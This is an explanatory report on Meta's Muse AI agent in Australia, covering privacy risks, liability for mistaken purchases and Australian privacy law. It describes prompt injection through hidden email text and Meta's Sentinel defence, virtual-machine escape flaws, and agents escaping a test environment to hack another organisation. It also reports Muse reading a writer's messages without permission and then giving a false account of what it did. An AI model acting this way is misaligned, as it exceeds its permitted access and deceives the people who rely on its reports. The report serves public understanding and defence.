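# Meta's Muse agent in Australia: expert warnings about privacy and liability for purchases

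## What Muse does and how it came to Australia

Muse is a personal AI agent from Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Users connect accounts such as email and a calendar, then ask Muse in a chat to do tasks such as sending an email, booking a table or buying a gift. It asks for approval before actions that Meta considers sensitive. Meta launched Muse in the United States in September 2026 and in Australia that November. Australian experts warned about how much of a person's private life it can read and asked who pays when it books or buys the wrong thing. Both issues depend heavily on what Muse can access and what it does without asking.

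### From chatbot to agent

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that can take actions for a user, such as sending an email or placing an order, as well as answer questions. Dynamic Business' *Your next customer might be an AI agent with a budget* contrasts this with a chatbot, which drafts an email but leaves the user to send it. The article also cites the Australian Cyber Security Centre, the federal government's cyber security agency, which describes an agentic system as one that is linked to other software and can make a plan and carry it out without a person approving every step.

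If someone asks a chatbot for a table for four near the office on Friday, it will suggest a few restaurants, but the user still has to pick one, enter their details on the booking site and add the dinner to their calendar. Given the same one-sentence request, Muse can check the user's Google Calendar to see whether Friday is free, then search the reservation service OpenTable or open a restaurant's website in its own browser. It can fill in the form and come back with a time, and it will keep working if the user closes the app.

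An agent can also make mistakes that a chatbot cannot. In *Meta rolls out consumer AI agent in Singapore*, Koh (2026) tried Muse for The Straits Times and found that it easily made a restaurant reservation but could not cancel it, because it tried to log in to a nonexistent account on the booking platform Chope. Muse also recommended a restaurant that had recently shut, because nobody had updated its details on Google. A chatbot could have made the second error, which would have wasted a few minutes of the user's time. The failed cancellation is worse because the restaurant was still holding a table, and some restaurants charge people who don't turn up.

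Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the announcement of the American launch, says Muse needs the user's approval for sensitive actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase. It does not say whether Muse must ask before making a free reservation. Meta does promise a full record of everything Muse has done and plans to do, so a user could at least find the booking afterwards.

Muse also does some things without being asked. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes it as more proactive and longer-running than typical chatbots. In Koh's test, it monitored the weather forecast and sent reminders to take an umbrella. It also found an overseas trip in the reporter's phone calendar and flagged the visa rules for business travel. Meta's own, more ambitious examples include negotiating on the user's behalf, getting a better price for a car and lowering a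 bill. Such tasks require an agent to know a good deal about its user, and Meta has built Muse to remember details that a user mentions once.

### The launches

Muse first went on sale in the United States on 8 September 2026, for people aged 18 and over, and in Canada ten days later. Koh gives 8 September for both countries, but *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Now Available in Canada* (Blake, 2026) quotes Meta's post announcing the Canadian release on the afternoon of 18 September, so the later date is better supported. *Meta's Muse Gets Real-Time Voice and Expressive Avatars, Not in Canada Yet* (Blake, 2026) reported on 5 November that Muse was still missing from Canada's App Store.

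Even so, more than 10 million people in the two countries had set up accounts within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). That figure gives little indication of how many of them had let Muse access their email or spent money through it.

Muse launched in Japan, its first market outside North America, on 23 October, according to Japan Today's *Meta launches personal AI agent Muse in Japan*. Singapore followed on 28 October.

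Muse launched in Australia ten weeks after it launched in the United States. Dynamic Business reported the launch on Wednesday 18 November, which is the best local date. The date also appears as 17 November, probably because morning in Sydney is still the previous afternoon in California, where Meta has its headquarters.

Muse launched next in the United Kingdom. In *Meta's AI agent Muse launches in the UK*, published by Politico on 24 November, Clifton (2026) called Muse the first AI agent from a Big Tech company in the country and said regulators would be watching closely. Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) announced the European Union launch on 7 December.

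By the time Muse reached Australia, others had been using and criticising it for two months. In the United States, Koh writes, cybersecurity experts had urged people to be careful about giving an agent full access to their personal details, because it might do something unexpected. In July OpenAI had disclosed that its agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI software, to finish a task. Anthropic, Google and Meta soon said that their own systems had hacked other organisations. None of those incidents involved Muse.

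When new users register, Meta warns them that Muse may make mistakes and tells them to review its work. According to ChannelNews' *Meta’s New Muse AI Agent Can Send Emails, Make Payments & Shop*, an Australian trade report on the American launch, Meta said Muse had reached the minimum safety threshold for release.

### The Australian product

Adults in Australia can use Muse at muse.ai or through apps for iPhone, Android and Mac. Will Easton, who runs Meta in Australia and New Zealand, pitched it as a way to save people work, and gave gift shopping and holiday booking as examples.

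The basic version is free, and Meta says it covers most of what people need. Heavier users can pay for a subscription. Prices abroad give some idea of the cost. Plans are US$20 or US$100 a month in the United States, and range from S$22 to S$139 in Singapore, where the free version has a weekly usage limit. Alexandr Wang, a Meta executive, told Axios that subscriptions help cover computing costs for "real power users". Muse carries no advertising, but Wang also said Meta was exploring commerce opportunities that could bring in more revenue. If Meta earns money from what people buy through Muse, it will have a financial interest in which shop the agent picks.

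Muse connects to other services, such as a mailbox or a shop, through links called connectors that the user sets up. Dynamic Business lists the connectors Meta offered Australians at launch.

| Connector | What Muse can do with it |
|---|---|
| Gmail | Manage email; the user can let it read without letting it send |
| Google Calendar and Google Contacts | Help coordinate schedules |
| Instagram | Draw on posts the user has saved |
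| OpenTable | Make restaurant reservations |
| Shopify | Find products from Shopify merchants and take them through checkout, with approval |
| Stripe Link | Pay with a single-use virtual card limited to the amount the user approved |
| Shop Pay | Pay for purchases |
| Ticketmaster | Find concerts and sport, and compare tickets and seats |

Unlike other services, Facebook, Instagram and Threads connect to Muse automatically if the user keeps those accounts in the same Accounts Centre, Meta's shared settings page for its apps. Users may therefore have Instagram linked to the agent without ever having considered it.

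Muse can use services it has no connector for, because it has a browser. Koh found that it could research, look for free tables and hunt for deals across the open web without any direct integration. This matters for the legal questions because Shopify has agreed to open its checkout to Muse, while a small hotel with a booking form on its website has made no such agreement and may not know that software filled in the form.

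Some large companies, including Amazon, JPMorgan Chase, Delta Air Lines and the American railway Amtrak, block other companies' agents, partly over security and partly because their commercial interests conflict. Walmart plans instead to let shoppers create a separate profile for an agent, so that its purchases stay apart from their own.

In Australia, Meta arrived with nine local businesses on its side:

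- Canva, which makes design software
- Domain and realestate.com.au, the two big property listing sites
- Kogan, an online retailer
- MECCA, a chain of beauty shops
- Officeworks, which sells office and school supplies
- SWEAT, a fitness app
- ShopBack, which pays shoppers cash back on purchases
- Ticketek, a ticket seller

Their statements to Dynamic Business are positive but mostly short on detail. The clearest come from Canva, which mentions making party invitations and proposal decks, and from the property sites, which say Muse would show listings and suburb information. Ticketek mentions fans finding and booking events more easily. Officeworks says only that it looks forward to exploring the technology. Kogan's marketing chief welcomes agents because they compare products on specifications and price, but doesn't explain whether Muse will be able to place orders on Kogan's site. That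 detail matters most to someone worried about a purchase going wrong, because buying four concert tickets creates far more risk than showing a user some flats to rent.

Most of these features were not yet fully available. Meta said that the partners' features would roll out progressively, some of them after launch, so on 18 November Muse could not yet work with every partner Meta had named. Support for Meta's AI glasses was also still to come, as was a version of Muse that encrypts a user's data with a key that only the user holds. In September, Meta had promised that version for later in the year.

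Australians could also use two other functions from the start. One was real-time voice conversation with Muse on a phone, on the web or on a Mac, which Meta had begun releasing in the United States only on 5 November. The other was Spaces, where a user describes an idea and Muse builds a custom tool for it, such as a shopping hub. Shop Pay had also progressed since September, when Meta described it as coming soon.

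Few Australian businesses outside that group of nine had prepared for AI agents as customers. In a monthly survey for the National AI Centre, a government body that promotes the use of AI, 43% of small and medium-sized businesses said they had adopted AI to some extent between December 2025 and February 2026. The centre described more complex uses, including agents, as largely untapped. The survey covered businesses' own use of AI rather than how they deal with other people's agents, but it suggests that many of the shops and restaurants Muse contacts will have no policy for dealing with it.

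### Three regulators

A single errand can fall under several Australian laws. If Muse reads an email about a birthday, finds a present and pays for it by card, separate federal regulators oversee the handling of personal information, the dealings with the shop and the payment.

The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) enforces the Privacy Act 1988, the federal law on how organisations handle personal information, and takes complaints from people who think an organisation has mishandled theirs. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) and state and territory agencies enforce the Australian Consumer Law, the national law on misleading conduct, unfair contract terms and consumers' rights in goods and services. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) regulates financial services and administers the ePayments Code, which binds the banks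 and other payment providers that choose to sign up. Among other things, the code determines who bears the loss when money leaves an account without the holder's knowledge and consent.

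## What Australian experts warned and how Meta replied

Neither the privacy warning nor the question of who pays for mistakes can be reliably attributed to a named Australian expert speaking in launch week. So it is unclear what the experts advised users to do, where they disagreed, or whether any saw benefits in Muse or thought existing law was adequate.

Some launch coverage resembled a product guide. Darko (2026) quoted only Meta's Will Easton in *Would you give an AI access to your wallet?*, an article for the radio station 5AU, and ended by telling readers it was time to let AI wait on hold for them.

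Two months earlier, in September, iTnews' *Security researcher says don't install Meta's Muse AI assistant* had given Australian readers a much blunter warning, reporting that the researcher considered the agent insecure. The warning came before Muse launched in Australia.

### Access to private accounts

Meta's main answer on security is that Muse can use connected services without having access to passwords or payment methods, because it runs on a separate cloud computer that Meta calls Muse Secure VM. Muse also needs approval for sensitive actions.

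Neither safeguard does much for someone who doesn't want an AI agent reading their email. Muse can read a connected mailbox without seeing the password, and Meta's examples of sensitive actions don't include reading. The option to let Muse read email without sending any could prevent an embarrassing message to an employer, but Muse could still read the payslips and medical results in the inbox, along with messages from friends who never agreed to share them with Meta's agent.

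### What Meta may do with the information

Meta's most specific statement about training its AI models on users' conversations came with the American launch. David Singleton, a Meta vice president of engineering, said that for users who don't opt out, Meta would scrub "critical personally identifying information" from their conversations before using them for training, according to The Week's *Meta says its Muse personal AI assistant which can spend your money* (2026).

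The word "critical" allows Meta to keep some identifying details. Names and phone numbers are fairly easy to remove, but a long conversation about a wedding in a small town could identify the couple even without them. Easton's published launch remarks were about gifts and holidays and did not address training.

Meta's partners may also gain information when people shop through agents. Karen Chapple of Ticketek told Dynamic Business that venues and content owners benefit from "richer data" when fans can find and book events more easily. She didn't specify which data. It could be little more than ticket sales, but users would need to know whether it included anything Muse had collected from their other accounts.

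Meta had already faced a privacy dispute in Australia over a different product with a similar name. In July 2026 it announced Muse Image, an image generator that would let people use photos from other users' public accounts without the owners' consent or knowledge, as ACS's *Privacy fears over Meta's new AI image generation tool* reported. Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group, asked the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner to investigate whether any default processing of people's facial data complied with the Australian Privacy Principles, the 13 rules in the Privacy Act on collecting, using, disclosing and securing personal information. The group also urged Instagram users to turn off all AI sharing settings or make their accounts private. Meta withdrew the feature after the criticism. Default settings matter for the Muse agent too, since some users' Instagram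 accounts connect to it automatically.

### Who pays for a mistake

Easton linked the launch to Christmas shopping. "With the festive season coming up, the timing couldn't be better," he said in remarks that Darko quoted. However, if shoppers receive the wrong item, a replacement may not arrive before Christmas.

Having to approve every purchase may reassure people who are reluctant to let software decide for them. In the National AI Centre's survey, around 65% of the businesses not planning to adopt AI cited distrust of AI decision-making or a strong preference for human control. Those answers concerned the businesses' own processes, so they are only a rough guide to how shoppers feel.

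Approval should make it less likely that Muse buys something without the user's knowledge, but users can still approve a mistake. Someone might approve two concert tickets without noticing that Muse has picked the wrong night. The seller would have delivered what Muse ordered, and the user would have approved it, but the error would have begun with Meta's product. Easton did not say in the published remarks whether Meta would refund the user in such a case.

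Google was releasing a shopping agent in Australia at about the same time. Darko reports that Google's Gemini assistant keeps purchases within a spending cap set in advance. Both this cap and Muse's single-use virtual card limit how much a mistake can cost, but someone still has to bear the loss. Without a refund promise from Meta, the user would have to try to recover the money from the shop, through the bank or by legal means.

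## What Muse can see and where the data goes

Email is the most revealing account most people could connect to Muse. Suppose a woman in Brisbane connects Gmail so that Muse can track builders' quotes for her kitchen renovation. Her mailbox also holds payslips, a letter from a medical specialist and years of messages from her sister.

### Connecting the mailbox

She first chooses whether Muse can only read her email or also send it. Read-only access is enough to compare quotes. If she later wants Muse to chase a builder who hasn't replied, she will have to allow sending.

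Meta's launch announcement mentions no way to limit reading to one folder or sender, so letting Muse read the quotes may also let it read the specialist's letter. Read-only access can also put other accounts at risk, because many websites let people reset a password through an emailed link. Muse has its own browser and could in principle open such a link if an attacker tricked it.

Her Facebook, Instagram and Threads accounts may already have connected automatically. Muse can also go beyond the connectors Meta listed for Australia by writing its own for services that have an interface for outside software, according to Sheasha's *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (2026), an engineering post Meta published on the day of the American launch.

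*Meta Muse Ranks Second in AI App Data Collection Comparison* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that Muse's privacy disclosures list 31 types of data. The comparison came from Surfshark, which sells privacy software. The count shows roughly how broad the collection can be, but not how much Meta collects about any one person.

### Inside Muse Secure VM

Each Muse user gets a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, which holds their files, Muse's notes and the credentials for connected services. Many virtual machines can run on one physical server, each isolated from the others.

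Sheasha describes two separate areas on each machine. Muse works in one, with its browser and tools, and handles emails and web pages written by strangers there. The other holds credentials and security systems. An attacker who took full control of Muse's area should not be able to control the rest of the machine.

Hiding the renovator's passwords from Muse protects her if a fake banking site asks the agent for one. It protects her much less once Muse has logged in to a real account, because an agent can do damage there without knowing the password.

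Some of her email leaves the virtual machine. When she asks which quote is cheapest, an AI model has to process the builders' messages, and Sheasha writes that Muse sends "limited data" out of the machine for inference (running the AI model) and telemetry (technical reports on how the product is working). Most AI products send text to a central model, but this makes the separate computer less self-contained than Meta's marketing might suggest.

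Meta could also look inside the machine. David Singleton, the Meta vice president who spoke about training at the American launch, said company policy barred access to users' Muse data but that access was technically possible. SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026) also reported this limit. The policy may deter a curious employee, but it offers less protection against a hacker who obtains an employee's access, and Meta can change it.

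### What Muse remembers

Muse writes notes about what it reads. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (6 October 2026) analysed the agent's internal instructions. Every hour, Muse updates pages about the user and about people who come up in the user's chats, messages and emails. The pages record how people met, what interests they share and what they have argued about. Muse also reviews the day's conversations each night.

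The renovator could therefore end up with pages about her builder and her sister, perhaps with a note about a disagreement over money. The instructions tell Muse to infer goals users have never stated and to notice which kinds of prompting work on them. In one example, Muse records that a user responds better to short nudges after 10 pm, which might help someone remember to pay a bill but would also be valuable to anyone trying to sell them something.

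Meta did not dispute the findings. A spokesperson told TIME that Muse remembers what matters to users, including information about others that they choose to share, so that it can be a helpful assistant. An assistant does need to remember some of this, such as which builder the renovator hired. But "choose to share" overstates how much choice a user exercises when connecting a mailbox. The renovator chose to share some quotes, but connecting her mailbox also shared thousands of other messages.

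TIME found the instructions in files that users can open through Muse's file browser. Users can also export a copy of their files. Singleton said Meta wanted people to be able to look at the instructions. This is unusually open, though TIME doubted that most users knew about it. The instructions show only what Meta tells Muse to do, not how detailed or accurate the notes on a particular person are.

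Other instructions seem likely to encourage people to confide in Muse. They tell it to strengthen its relationship with the user, pick up on inside jokes, and never call itself "AI" in voice conversations.

### Disconnecting and deleting

When the kitchen is finished, the renovator can disconnect Gmail, which should stop Muse from reading new mail. In its launch announcement, Meta does not explain whether disconnecting also deletes the notes Muse has already made from the mailbox, or how long Meta keeps them.

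Users can tell Muse to forget specific things, but TIME found that this doesn't necessarily erase the chat message in which they first mentioned them. Muse's instructions are not to point out that the original message may still be visible. Someone who asks Muse to forget a diagnosis could reasonably believe that it has gone from the chat too.

To delete as much of their information as possible, a user would have to disconnect the account, ask Muse to forget what it learned, and check the files for any remaining pages about them or their family. Even then, if Meta had already trained a model on one of their conversations, it couldn't easily remove that conversation from the model.

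### Training and advertising

By default, Meta can use what people ask Muse to improve its AI models, according to Axios. Meta said in its announcement that users can opt out of having their "interactions" used for training.

It is harder to tell whether "interactions" includes the emails that Muse fetches. In November 2025, Meta added a line to *Privacy Matters* (2023), a general page about its AI features, saying that it may train its AI on messages people choose to share with those features. That clearly covers a builder's email that the renovator pastes into the chat, but the wording could be read either way if Muse finds the same email through the Gmail connector. In *Meta’s Muse AI agent is a commercial surveillance network*, a fierce critique, Walsh (2026) wrote that Meta trains by default on the agent's activity as well as on users' interactions. Someone who doesn't want a mailbox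 used for training would be wise to opt out before connecting it.

Opting out of training may not stop all reuse of a user's data. TIME found instructions for Muse agents to "teach each other through shared lessons", such as when a nudge is most persuasive, after removing names and other identifying details. Meta said it uses these lessons to improve the product overall and does not pass them directly between users' machines. It did not make clear in that reply or in the launch announcement whether the training opt-out covers these lessons.

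Meta is clearer about advertising. It says Muse does not share conversations, or the data in a user's virtual machine, with Meta's advertising systems. That promise doesn't obviously cover information that reaches Meta by another route. Many online shops use Meta's advertising tools to report sales to the company, and they could presumably report purchases made by Muse.

It is unclear whether Australians get the same default settings as Americans. According to GeekRadar's *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls for access* (2026), users in the European Union decide separately what Muse can read, whether their conversations can help improve Meta's models, and whether to approve an email or purchase. Americans also had a training opt-out separate from their connectors, so the European version may differ less from the American one than it first appears. Refusing Muse permission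 to send email does not turn training off, so Australians who want to opt out of training need to check that setting separately.

### Hostile text and the Sentinel

An attacker can misuse Muse without breaking into the virtual machine. In an attack known as prompt injection, someone hides instructions in text that an AI agent is likely to read. The renovator might receive an email that looks like a quote but contains a line she wouldn't see, perhaps because it is in white letters on a white background. Muse would read that line, which could tell any AI assistant to forward her latest bank statement to a certain address.

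The trick can work because a language model receives the user's request and the email as text, and it can't always distinguish the instructions it should follow from the rest. A web page or calendar invitation can carry the same kind of message. Meta's guidance for developers lists leaks of private data and forced actions on a user's behalf among the possible results. It draws on what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta", the combination of private data, text from untrusted sources and a way to send information out. Muse has all three once a user connects a mailbox.

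Meta's main defence is the Sentinel, a second system that checks whatever Muse tries to send to the internet. It runs separately from Muse on the same virtual machine, and Muse can't override it. Singleton said the Sentinel checks whether the user or the system has already given permission for the action. If not, it prompts the user for approval. The prompt doesn't pass through the AI model, so hostile text can't change its wording. The renovator should see a request to email her bank statement to a stranger, and she could refuse. Separate AI models also check the inputs and outputs of Muse's main model for signs of an attack.

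This design is sensible, and better than relying on the agent to notice that someone is deceiving it. It still depends on the permissions being narrow and on the user reading each approval request. Axios raised the risk that people will approve requests by reflex. Someone who has approved 30 harmless requests in a week may not look closely at the next one.

The Sentinel also does little to prevent bad advice. A dishonest builder could hide a line telling AI assistants to describe his quote as the best value. If Muse followed that instruction, nothing suspicious would leave the machine, and the renovator would get the wrong recommendation.

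Sheasha writes that Muse will sometimes be attacked through the data it reads, and that Meta designed it on that assumption. The company pays researchers up to US$130,000 for demonstrating a successful prompt injection that affects one user.

### Flaws found before launch

In *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, Koebler (2026) reported for the technology site 404 Media that Meta's engineers had found several flaws in the weeks before the American release. Some could have allowed a "VM escape", in which a user's agent breaks out of its virtual machine and reaches the system that runs it or other users' virtual machines. According to a Meta employee and internal documents, at least one flaw could have let an ordinary Muse user read sensitive internal databases.

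The problem reached Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. In an internal post on 18 September, three executives wrote that a push to strengthen the system had begun on 27 August and had lasted a "handful of weeks and weekends". Muse launched less than two weeks into that work, which probably continued after the public had begun connecting accounts. The engineers reduced how many systems Muse could reach and restricted where it could connect.

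Koebler's source called some of the fixes "half-baked" and said many senior engineers thought a massive data breach was inevitable. This is one anonymous person's account of what colleagues believed. The executives' post is stronger evidence because they confirmed both the spike in reported escapes and the timing. Koebler notes that a security rush before a big launch is not unusual. Koebler describes what an attacker could have done with the flaws but does not report that anyone used them to steal data. Meta replied that it was proud of its work to make Muse safe, secure and private. It offers up to US$300,000, its highest listed reward, to anyone who finds another escape.

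Staff also reported more ordinary problems before the launch, including Muse stalling and ignoring errors, according to the news site Forkast. An ignored error may do little harm when an agent is sorting emails, but it could be expensive when the agent is making a booking.

### The promised Confidential VM

To address the concern that it can look inside users' machines, Meta is planning Muse Confidential VM, a version that only the user's own key can unlock. It would run in a protected area of the hardware that shields data even from the server's operator, and users would manage their keys on their own devices. Moxie Marlinspike, who created the encrypted messaging app Signal, has worked with Meta on the project. Meta plans to let selected security firms examine the code and to publish material that would let users check they are connecting to the genuine system.

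If it works as described, people would no longer have to rely on Meta's policy. But it was not available when Muse launched in Australia, so people who connected a mailbox then were using machines that Meta could technically access.

Encryption would not stop prompt injection either. To be useful, Muse would still have to read the renovator's email, including any instructions hidden in it.

### Messages read without permission

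TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission* reports that the agent browsed the writer's texts without consent and then gave a false account of what it was doing. One case can't show how often this happens, but it does show why access should be distinguished from permission. A user may connect an account for one job without expecting the agent to look through everything else in it.

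The false account is arguably the more serious failure, because people ask a chat assistant what it has just done, and this writer could not rely on the answer. Meta's promised activity record should be more reliable than the chat.

Walsh alleges that Meta employed human contractors to work on Muse without disclosing it. Meta's launch announcement describes an AI agent working on a dedicated computer and does not mention contractors. If contractors did handle users' tasks, they may have seen names, addresses or parts of emails. A user who was comfortable with software reading a medical letter might object to a stranger reading it.

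### People who never signed up

The renovator agreed to use Muse, but her mailbox also contains messages from her sister, who did not. The sister may have written about a separation or a health problem years before Muse existed. TIME found that Muse's hourly notes cover people who have never used it.

The sister also has no way to opt out, as Krištopaitytė (2026) pointed out in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*. Only the account holder can use Meta's controls. She can ask the renovator to disconnect Gmail or make Muse forget her, but only if she knows Muse is reading the mailbox. Krištopaitytė warns that Meta's 3.9 billion users could add details about their friends, family and contacts to Muse's memory, but that figure counts everyone who uses Meta's products, and far fewer use Muse.

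Meta isolates each user's machine from the others, which gives non-users some protection. If the sister's friends also use Muse, each agent may keep its own page about her, but Meta says one person's agent can't access another's data. That is less worrying than a single shared profile, though she still can't read or correct any of the pages.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American privacy group, warned in *Meta’s Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing* that the word "agent" may suggest a duty to act in the user's best interest, which today's AI agents do not have. The sister is in an even weaker position because Muse isn't working for her.

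Information about children can end up in these notes too. Meta offers Muse only to adults, but a parent's mailbox may contain school reports, allergy plans and emails about a falling-out between classmates. Connecting the mailbox gives Muse access to information about the parent's own child and, quite possibly, other people's children.

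## How Australian privacy law applies

When Muse reads the renovator's mailbox, Meta bears most of the duties under the Privacy Act, including some owed to people who have never used the agent. No Australian court appears to have applied the Act to a consumer AI agent, so several points are unsettled.

### Whether the Act binds Meta

An overseas company must comply with the Act if it carries on business in Australia. In 2020 the Australian Information Commissioner sued Meta, then named Facebook Inc, over the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a quiz app harvested Facebook users' details. Facebook argued that Australians dealt with its Irish subsidiary and that the American parent did no business in Australia.

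The Full Federal Court rejected that argument in February 2022, in *Facebook Inc v Australian Information Commissioner*. One reason was that the company installed cookies, small files used to recognise a returning user, on devices in Australia. The dispute was about whether the Commissioner could serve court papers on the company overseas, so the judges only needed to find an arguable case. The High Court agreed to hear an appeal but withdrew its permission in 2023 after a change to the court rules.

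The argument would be harder to make for Muse. Parliament amended the Act in December 2022 so that it no longer matters whether an overseas company collects or holds the information in Australia. Meta also launched Muse with Australian partners and a local executive to promote it.

### Collecting the mailbox

Under the Act, a company collects personal information when it gathers it to include in a record, and holds the information if it possesses or controls that record. Meta seems to control the records in Muse Secure VM, because it runs the machines and wrote the instructions under which Muse makes notes every hour. Meta could argue that the VM is in effect the renovator's own computer and that Meta only rents her the space, so she collects the information. That argument would be stronger for the promised Confidential VM, where only the user would have the key.

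If Meta does collect the user's email, Australian Privacy Principle (APP) 3 allows it to collect only what is reasonably necessary for its functions or activities. Builders' quotes easily meet that test when the user has asked Muse to compare them, but years of messages from her sister may not. Meta would argue that Muse has to look through all the emails to find the relevant ones. That is a reasonable justification for searching them, but a weaker one for keeping notes on what Muse finds.

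The rules are stricter for sensitive information, which includes details of a person's health, sexual orientation, religion, political opinions and criminal record. Meta can generally collect this information only if it reasonably needs it and the person it is about consents.

### One permission for a whole inbox

The Act defines consent only as "express consent or implied consent". The OAIC's guidelines add that the person must understand what they are agreeing to, agree voluntarily, and have the capacity to do so, and that the consent must be current and specific.

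The renovator's consent is probably voluntary, because she can use Muse without connecting Gmail. It is less clear that her consent is informed. A permission screen might state that Muse can read all her email, and she would presumably understand that, but she might not realise that this access also leads to notes on her relationships and habits. Instructions in a file that few people open are poor evidence that she agreed to those notes.

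The biggest problem is whether the consent is specific enough. A user who connects her mailbox to compare quotes also lets Muse read her specialist's letter. If she asks Muse to book a follow-up appointment, she has a specific reason to let it use the letter. But if she never mentions her health, Meta can rely only on the general mailbox permission, which is weak support for keeping a note of her diagnosis.

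Consent can also become outdated. Someone who connects their email for help with a kitchen renovation may leave it connected after the work is finished. Meta could reduce the problem by letting people limit access to a folder or a sender, or set an end date. Connecting a whole mailbox on the first day is close to the opposite of similar advice for businesses from the Australian Cyber Security Centre. Dynamic Business' *Letting AI act for you?* reports that the centre recommends starting AI agents with little access and widening it as trust builds.

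### Notice, training and overseas transfers

APP 5 requires Meta to take reasonable steps to tell people that it is collecting their information, why, and who it usually discloses it to. Meta can tell the renovator when she signs up. Emailing everyone who appears in her mailbox would be much harder to justify. Muse has their addresses, but doing this for every user would mean millions of unexpected emails, which would annoy people and reveal who uses the agent. APP 5 allows for cases where it is reasonable to give no notice, so Meta has a decent argument that it needn't write to these people individually.

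Training falls under APP 6. If Meta collects an email to help the renovator compare quotes, it generally needs her consent to use that email for something else, such as training. It doesn't need consent if she would reasonably expect the other use and that use is related to the original purpose, or directly related if the information is sensitive.

Meta's opt-out helps its case for training on chats, because many people know that AI companies learn from conversations, but someone who never noticed the setting hasn't clearly agreed to the training. Improving a model for everyone is also quite different from finding one woman a builder. The OAIC's 2024 guidance on training AI models recommends that a company seek consent, or offer a meaningful opt-out, where it can't clearly show that people expect the use. When the OAIC released its AI guides, Privacy Commissioner Carly Kind said organisations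 should not use AI products simply because they are available, Capital Brief's *Privacy regulator issues new AI guidance* reported.

If Meta removed enough identifying details that nobody could reasonably identify the person, the Act would no longer apply to the remaining information. Removing only "critical" details may not meet that standard.

APP 8, the rule on overseas transfers, protects Australians less than they might expect, because it applies only when a company discloses information to someone else overseas. If the American parent collects the renovator's email directly and stores it on its own servers in the United States, it hasn't disclosed the email to anyone, so APP 8 doesn't apply, though the other principles still do. APP 8 would apply if an Australian company passed the email to an American affiliate, or if Meta gave it to a contractor in another country. The company disclosing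 the email would have to take reasonable steps to make sure the recipient followed Australian rules, and would usually be liable if the recipient broke them.

### Security and deletion

Under APP 11, Meta must take reasonable steps to protect personal information from misuse, loss and unauthorised access. A 2024 amendment specified that these steps include technical and organisational measures. A successful hack would not by itself prove that Meta had breached APP 11, because the principle requires only reasonable steps.

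The separate area for credentials, the Sentinel and the rewards for finding flaws would all help Meta show that it took such care. Launching in the United States less than two weeks into an urgent effort to fix possible escapes from the virtual machines would count against it. The engineers had another ten weeks before the Australian launch, so a court would want to know which flaws remained in November.

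If someone stole users' data and serious harm was likely, Meta would have to notify the OAIC and the people affected. Those people could include the renovator and the people she corresponded with.

APP 11 also requires a company to destroy or de-identify information that it no longer needs for a purpose the Act permits. Once the renovator disconnects Gmail, Meta would need a reason to keep the notes Muse made from her emails. She may still want some of them, such as the builder's warranty details, but Meta would find it harder to justify keeping a page about her sister's separation.

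### A friend's diagnosis

Suppose a friend emails the renovator to say that he has Parkinson's disease. He has never used Muse and doesn't know that she does. That night Muse adds the diagnosis to its page about him.

The renovator has almost certainly not breached the Australian Privacy Principles, which don't apply to what an individual does with personal information for personal, family or household affairs. *Smart glasses are going mainstream* (Weatherall and Stilinovic, 2026) describes the same gap for people who film others with camera glasses, and adds that a company collecting the footage through an app would still have to obey privacy law. The renovator's exemption likewise doesn't extend to Meta.

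The friend's diagnosis is sensitive information, so Meta generally needs his consent to collect it. He agreed to the renovator reading his email, but that hardly implies he agreed to her AI agent recording his diagnosis under his name. She can't consent for him, and the Act's exceptions, such as a serious threat to someone's life, don't cover a friendly email. On the ordinary meaning of the principles, Meta seems to breach them once Muse writes the note.

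The friend's case against Meta becomes reasonably strong when Muse goes beyond storing his email and, following instructions that Meta wrote, picks out the diagnosis and makes a new record about him. A claim based on storage alone faces a serious objection, because Gmail also stores the email and nobody thinks Google must ask permission from every person whose illness somebody mentions. Email would be unworkable if the Act required that, so a court might treat an online service as storing the message for its user.

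If Meta held the note, it would owe him other duties. It would have to keep the note secure and probably could not use his diagnosis for training without his consent. Under APPs 12 and 13, he could ask Meta to show him the note and correct it, even though he has no access to Muse's controls.

He would find it hard to use those rights. He would first have to learn that the renovator uses Muse, and Meta would then have to look inside her virtual machine, which its own policy forbids. The page might also contain her private opinion of him, and Meta can refuse access if it would have an unreasonable impact on another person's privacy.

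### Suing over a serious invasion of privacy

The friend may also have a claim that doesn't depend on the APPs. Since 10 June 2025, people in Australia have been able to sue over a serious invasion of privacy under a statutory tort, a civil wrong created by legislation. Mallesons' *Privacy Law Annual Update 2025* (2025) lists this change among the year's notable reforms. The tort covers intruding on someone's seclusion, for example by watching them at home, and misusing information about them.

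The friend would have to show that he had a reasonable expectation of privacy, that the invasion was serious, and that the defendant acted intentionally or recklessly. The public interest in his privacy would also have to outweigh any competing public interest. He wouldn't have to prove that he lost money.

Suppose the renovator asks Muse to tell twelve guests that a dinner has moved to Saturday. Muse drafts a message explaining that her friend has an appointment with his neurologist on Friday, and she approves it without reading to the end. He would reasonably expect his diagnosis to stay private, and a court might well consider telling twelve people a serious invasion of privacy. His claim would still probably fail, because neither Meta nor the renovator meant to reveal it.

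A defendant is reckless, rather than merely careless, if they know of a substantial risk and take it when doing so is unjustifiable. Meta warns users that Muse may make mistakes, but that general warning doesn't show Meta knew Muse was likely to disclose a diagnosis. The claim would be much stronger if Meta had received hundreds of reports of Muse putting health details in invitations and hadn't fixed the fault. A court would consider what people at Meta knew and intended, not Muse's own "intentions".

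Hourly notes about non-users differ because they are a deliberate feature. Meta could still argue that it meant to build a useful memory, not to invade anyone's privacy, and that a note only one user can open is not a serious invasion. These arguments may fail for some notes, particularly those about a person's health or sex life.

The household exemption doesn't apply to this tort. If the renovator deliberately had Muse search old emails for the friend's medical history and published it, the friend could sue her. A court can award damages, order an apology or stop further publication. He would generally have to sue within a year of finding out.

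### The duty to disclose automated decisions

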